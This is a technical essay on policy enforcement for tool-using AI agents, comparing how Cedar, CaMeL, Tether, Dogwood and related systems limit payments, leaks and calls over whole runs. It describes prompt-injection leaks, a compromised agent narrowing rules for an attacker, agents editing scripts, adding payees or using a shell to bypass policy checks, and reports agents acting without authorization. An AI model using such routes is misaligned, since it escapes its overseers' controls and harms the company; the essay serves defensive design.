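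Progent lets a company set generic policies that hold for every task, and Shi and colleagues claim that a task policy can never allow more than these do. Their published algorithm doesn't support this claim, because the task policy applies whenever no generic rule matches a call. Suppose the company writes the parent policy as a generic allow rule. A payment of 5000 doesn't match the rule, so a carelessly written task policy can allow it. A payment of 900 to an approved payee does match, so it goes through even if the task policy sets a limit of 180. A generic rule that forbids payments to unapproved payees and payments above 1000 avoids both problems.

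## What comparing policies call by call cannot show

A child policy contained in its parent can still let an agent do harm, because the parent may allow harmful calls, or calls that do harm only in combination. A containment proof also assumes that a call's effects can be determined from its arguments, that the data used in the decision is accurate, and that the agent cannot use its tools without a policy check.

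### A narrow policy inside a harmful one

Suppose a fraudulent firm gets onto the company's list of approved payees. A child policy that allows payments of up to 200 only to approved payees with this firm's name is contained in the parent policy from the payment example, yet every payment it permits is fraudulent. An attacker can arrange this deliberately. Niyikiza warns that a compromised agent in the middle of a delegation chain can narrow constraints to suit an attacker while following all the rules of his format.

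The best remedy is to check the outermost policy against a list of requests that must never be allowed, such as payments to firms that failed a fraud check. Cedar's analysis can prove that two policy sets have no allowed request in common. If the outermost policy allows nothing on the list, neither does any policy contained in it, so one proof covers the whole chain. People still have to decide which requests belong on the list.

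### Permitted calls that add up to a leak

Suppose a policy lets an agent read customer files and send messages to people outside the company. A planted instruction gets the agent to read a file and then send its contents to an attacker. If nothing in the request or the entity store reflects the earlier call, a Cedar policy can prevent the leak only by forbidding one of the two calls altogether.

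Containment extends from single calls to sequences. If the child allows only calls that the parent allows, and both use the same data at each step, then the parent also allows every sequence that the child allows. But here the parent allows the leak, so the child may too. Niyikiza acknowledges that his tokens do not restrict the order or number of permitted calls, so a token for payments of up to 200 allows a hundred such payments before it expires.

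Some rules for agents do not need history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes rules about the current call, rules that depend on earlier data or timing, and rules about the meaning of free text. On its recorded runs from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC, five of its rules needed only the current call, but a rule about where a payee's details came from needed the history.

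### A running total in the request

An application can record what happened earlier and pass the record to Cedar in the context. If the schema for the payment example gains an integer field called `spent`, the parent policy can set a budget of 3000:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_payment",
  resource in Group::"approved"
) when {
  context.amount >= 0 &&
  context.amount <= 1000 &&
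  context.spent + context.amount <= 3000
};
```

The first condition matters more than before, because a negative payment would lower the total and make room for further spending.

Let a child policy have the same form, with limits of 200 per payment and 500 in total. With $m$ for the amount and $t$ for the total so far, a counterexample must satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
&0 \le m \le 200 \land t+m \le 500\\
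&\land\ \lnot(0 \le m \le 1000 \land t+m \le 3000)
\end{aligned}$$

This has no solution, so the child is contained in the parent for every possible total. If the addition overflows, the child denies the payment.

To conclude that an agent under the parent policy never spends more than 3000, one also has to know how the total changes between calls:

$$\begin{aligned}
t_0 &= 0\\
t_{n+1} &= \begin{cases} t_n + m_n & \text{if the policy allows payment } n\\ t_n & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
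\end{aligned}$$

If $t_n$ is at most 3000, then so is $t_{n+1}$, because the policy allows a payment only if $t_n + m_n \le 3000$. The total therefore never exceeds the budget. The policy guarantees the inequality, but the application's code has to make the equations true. They fail if the code reads the same total for two simultaneous payments or loses the total in a restart.

Delegation can also lead to overspending. The containment formula uses one $t$ for both policies, so it treats parent and child as sharing a total. Suppose an agent gives three helpers its own policy, each with a separate total. Every helper's policy is contained in the parent's, but together the helpers can spend 9000. A containment check misses this because it compares one child with one parent and does not add up the children's spending. The application must either keep a shared total or divide the budget among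 the helpers.

### From one call to a whole run

The same reasoning works for any record of earlier calls. Suppose both policies use the same record $h$, and the same code updates it. If $A(h,x)$ implies $B(h,x)$ for every record $h$ and call $x$, then B permits every run that A permits. A check that treats the history as unknown is therefore sound for whole runs.

The comparison is no longer complete, because the solver also considers records that the code never produces. Suppose a child keeps the total limit of 500 but drops the limit on single payments. The solver can return a counterexample with a total of −600 and a payment of 1100, which the child allows and the parent denies. In practice the total is never negative, so the child never allows a payment above 500. The developer can remove the false alarm by adding `context.spent >= 0` to the child.

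A complete check would consider only records that can occur. Dougherty and colleagues do this for applications with a finite model, but no general procedure exists if totals can grow without limit. Suppose calls can raise and lower two totals, and rules can test whether a total is zero and which call came last. As in the argument about CEL, two unlimited counters are enough to run any program, so permit rules can make an agent's calls follow the program's instructions. Let A be such a policy with an added rule that permits a call named "finish" when the program ends, and let B be A without this rule. Over whole runs, A is contained in B exactly when the program never ends, so containment is undecidable. Cedar's 64-bit integers allow only finitely many totals, but far too many to check one by one.

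### A flag for private data

A true-or-false field can stop the leak in the customer-file example:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_message",
  resource
) when {
  context.hasReadPrivate
} unless {
  resource in Group::"staff"
};
```

If a policy set includes this rule, the solver can prove that no message leaves the company while the flag is true. The code must set the flag whenever private data reaches the agent, including through a search result or a helper's report.

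*OpenAgentFlow* (2026) keeps such records in the enforcement layer and does not rely on an agent's claims about where data came from when deciding a call. It records sensitive values as they appear and searches later calls for them, including calls by other agents. This matching probably misses some values that an agent has reworded or encoded.

The flag is also crude, because once the agent has read one private file, it cannot send any message outside the company, even one unrelated to the file. Avoiding this requires labeling individual pieces of data.

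### CaMeL: labels on values

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, tracks such labels inside a small program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds temporal logic to CaMeL, describes how it works:

1. A privileged language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in restricted Python.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted sources when the plan calls for it.
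3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

If a document contains a planted instruction to send a contract elsewhere, the quarantined model may read the instruction but cannot change the plan. The attacker might still get that model to extract the wrong email address. A policy can then deny the message because the new recipient is not allowed to read the contract.

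*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's prompt injections while completing a comparable share of tasks. The design suits tasks whose steps are known in advance better than tasks whose steps are listed in an email, because the privileged model has to plan without reading the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which studies CaMeL in systems of several agents, predicts that CaMeL will reduce the number of completed tasks by less as models get better at planning and writing code.

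If CaMeL's policies can be arbitrary programs, containment between them is undecidable. But many policies of this kind need little more than set membership, which Cedar can express. With the message's permitted readers in the context, the condition would be:

```
context.bodyReaders.contains(resource)
```

The solver treats the set of readers as unknown, so containment stays decidable for each call. The interpreter must still set the labels correctly. When it combines two documents, for example, it should label the result as readable only by people who may read both.

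### Tether: labels on files

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to control agents that run shell commands. In its example, an agent may upload status reports to an outside site but not the company's inventory. The agent uploads a harmless report, copies the inventory over the report file, and then runs exactly the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copying gave the report file the inventory's "Sensitive" label.

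Tether also keeps a label $T$ for the agent's working memory. With $\sigma(f)$ for the label on the contents of file $f$, and $\sqcup$ for the least restrictive label that covers two others, the rules for reading and writing are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{read } f:\quad & T \leftarrow T \sqcup \sigma(f)\\
\text{write } f:\quad & \sigma(f) \leftarrow \sigma(f) \sqcup T
\end{aligned}$$

A direct copy gets the same label as the original file and leaves $T$ unchanged, so the agent can still upload unrelated public files afterwards. The label also carries over when the file is copied through any number of temporary files, and one rule about uploads covers all of these cases.

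Sistla and colleagues tested a single policy on two collections of coding-agent runs, changing only the initial labels for each task:

| Benchmark | Runs with an attack | Harmless runs | Attacks blocked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 | 218 | 100% | 2.3% |
| LinuxArena | 145 | 1,372 | 100% | 5.0% |

The percentages cover only runs that Tether can trace completely. They exclude runs with, for example, database queries or background services, which Tether can detect and block but not follow in detail. They also exclude attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as an agent writing a subtle bug into a file it is allowed to edit. The 100% is therefore strong evidence about leaks that Tether can trace, but it is not the share of all attacks that Tether would stop.

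Tether's policies are written in Lean, the language used for Cedar's proofs. Tether's developers can prove that a policy has a chosen property, such as no network access after reading a sensitive file, but someone must supply each proof for Lean to check, so this is not a general procedure for comparing policies. A solver could decide containment for simple rules like the one on uploads, which only compares a label with a fixed limit, if there are finitely many labels.

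### Rules about the order of calls

Other systems let a policy refer directly to earlier calls. Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, can prevent the double payment that a ceiling on each call allows. In an example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, an agent may transfer funds only if no transfer has completed since the last approval, so each approval allows one transfer. But like the earlier cap on completed transfers, this rule would probably fail to stop the agent from sending several transfers at once.

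Changing a policy can also erase the history that a rule depends on. According to AWS, adding or updating a temporal policy ends all active sessions that use such policies, and a new session starts with no history. Suppose an agent has spent 2900 of a budget of 3000, and its owner lowers the budget to 2000. The new policy is stricter, but in a new session the agent can spend almost 2000 more.

InfoQ reports that Dogwood builds on a subset of metric first-order temporal logic, which describes events, their data and the time between them. Containment is undecidable for the full logic, but that does not settle whether it is decidable for Dogwood's subset. A partial check is possible either way, although Cedar's own tools do not offer one. A tool could replace each temporal condition with an unknown true-or-false value, using the same value wherever that condition appears. It could then prove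 that adding an amount limit to a temporal permit rule narrows the rule, but not that an approval within the past hour is also an approval within the past two hours.

*Agentproof* (2026) uses a more limited language, whose rules refer to tool names, types of action, decisions and tags. It turns each rule into a finite automaton, which has two or three states for the simplest kinds of rule. A program can decide whether one such rule is contained in another, even for whole runs, by running both automata side by side, as it can for regular expressions.

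A child rule can set a deadline that its parent lacks and still allow sequences the parent forbids. Suppose the parent rule requires a receipt after every payment and before the next one, while the child rule requires a receipt within two steps of every payment. The sequence payment, payment, receipt satisfies the child rule but violates the parent. A counterexample here is a sequence of calls instead of a single request. To get this exact answer, the rules must not compare amounts or payees.

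Some of the proofs for history-dependent policies concern enforcement and don't show that one policy is contained in another. *LEANGUARD* (2026) proves in Lean that its evaluator follows the definition of its language, which can express conditions such as "once" and "since" within a time window. The proof works for any basic conditions, so whether containment is decidable depends on which conditions policy authors may use. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) uses a solver to check each proposed call together with the calls before it, and proves that a run that satisfied the rules before a call still satisfies them afterwards.

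### When the arguments do not reveal the effect

A policy that permits an agent to run `python report.py` does not limit what the script does. The agent may be able to edit the file first and so change what the command does without changing its text. Rules about a command's text therefore only weakly limit its effects, even if a solver can compare those rules exactly.

Tether deals with this by running each command in a temporary copy of the file system. It records the program's requests to the operating system, holds back network traffic, and translates what it observes into actions such as "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows every action, the changes take effect; otherwise Tether discards them. If Tether cannot determine whether data moved between two files, it treats the data as moved, which causes some of the false alarms.

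AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a runtime for scripts that agents write in Rhai, a small language without built-in access to the system. A script can reach the machine only through operations that the runtime provides, and the runtime checks each one against a Cedar policy. Containment proofs then apply to operations such as reading a file, however the script is written. This solves the problem of hidden effects but not the problem of history, since scripts can still combine permitted operations in harmful ways.

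Even an ordinary tool can act on the wrong resource. Niyikiza makes each tool responsible for resolving its arguments to the correct resource, because the token authorizes only the call as the agent presents it.

### When the facts are false

Suppose an attacker persuades a clerk to replace Kite Print's bank details with the attacker's own. The agent then pays 180 to Kite Print, an approved payee, as its policy permits, and the attacker receives the money. A containment proof for that policy is still correct, because the solver does not check whether the data in the entity store is true.

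The agent may also be able to change the facts itself. If it has a tool for adding payees to "approved", it can add a payee and then make a payment that the policy would have denied before. The company should not give such a tool to any agent whose permissions depend on the data the tool changes, and should require separate confirmation of new bank details.

Dogwood can check an agent's claims against earlier tool results. In another example from AWS, an agent may transfer money only to an account that a lookup returned within the past hour, so an account number the model invented fails the check. The check is only as reliable as the lookup. InfoQ adds that anyone who runs Dogwood independently needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and separate histories for different customers.

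### Calls that never reach the enforcement point

An agent with a shell, a network connection and the company's banking password can pay a supplier without calling send_payment, and no policy at the gateway applies to that payment. AWS accordingly limits its claim to tool traffic that passes through the gateway. In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had acted on outside systems without authorization. A policy can stop such actions only if they pass through a component that enforces it.

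Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer, recommends running the agent in an isolated environment and enforcing policy outside it. In his example, the environment allows only one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. The company can then calculate the most it could lose through refunds, whatever instructions an attacker plants. Enforcing this rule requires both a limit on each call and a record of earlier refunds. The isolation must also work, and the refund system's passwords should stay outside the environment so that the agent could do little with a direct connection.

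For its temporal policies, AWS requires a token that identifies the workload to accompany the request through every service in a chain. AWS's gateway and runtime forward the token automatically within one account and region, but customers must program any component of their own in between to forward it. The policies do not control requests from a gateway to an agent runtime in another account or region.
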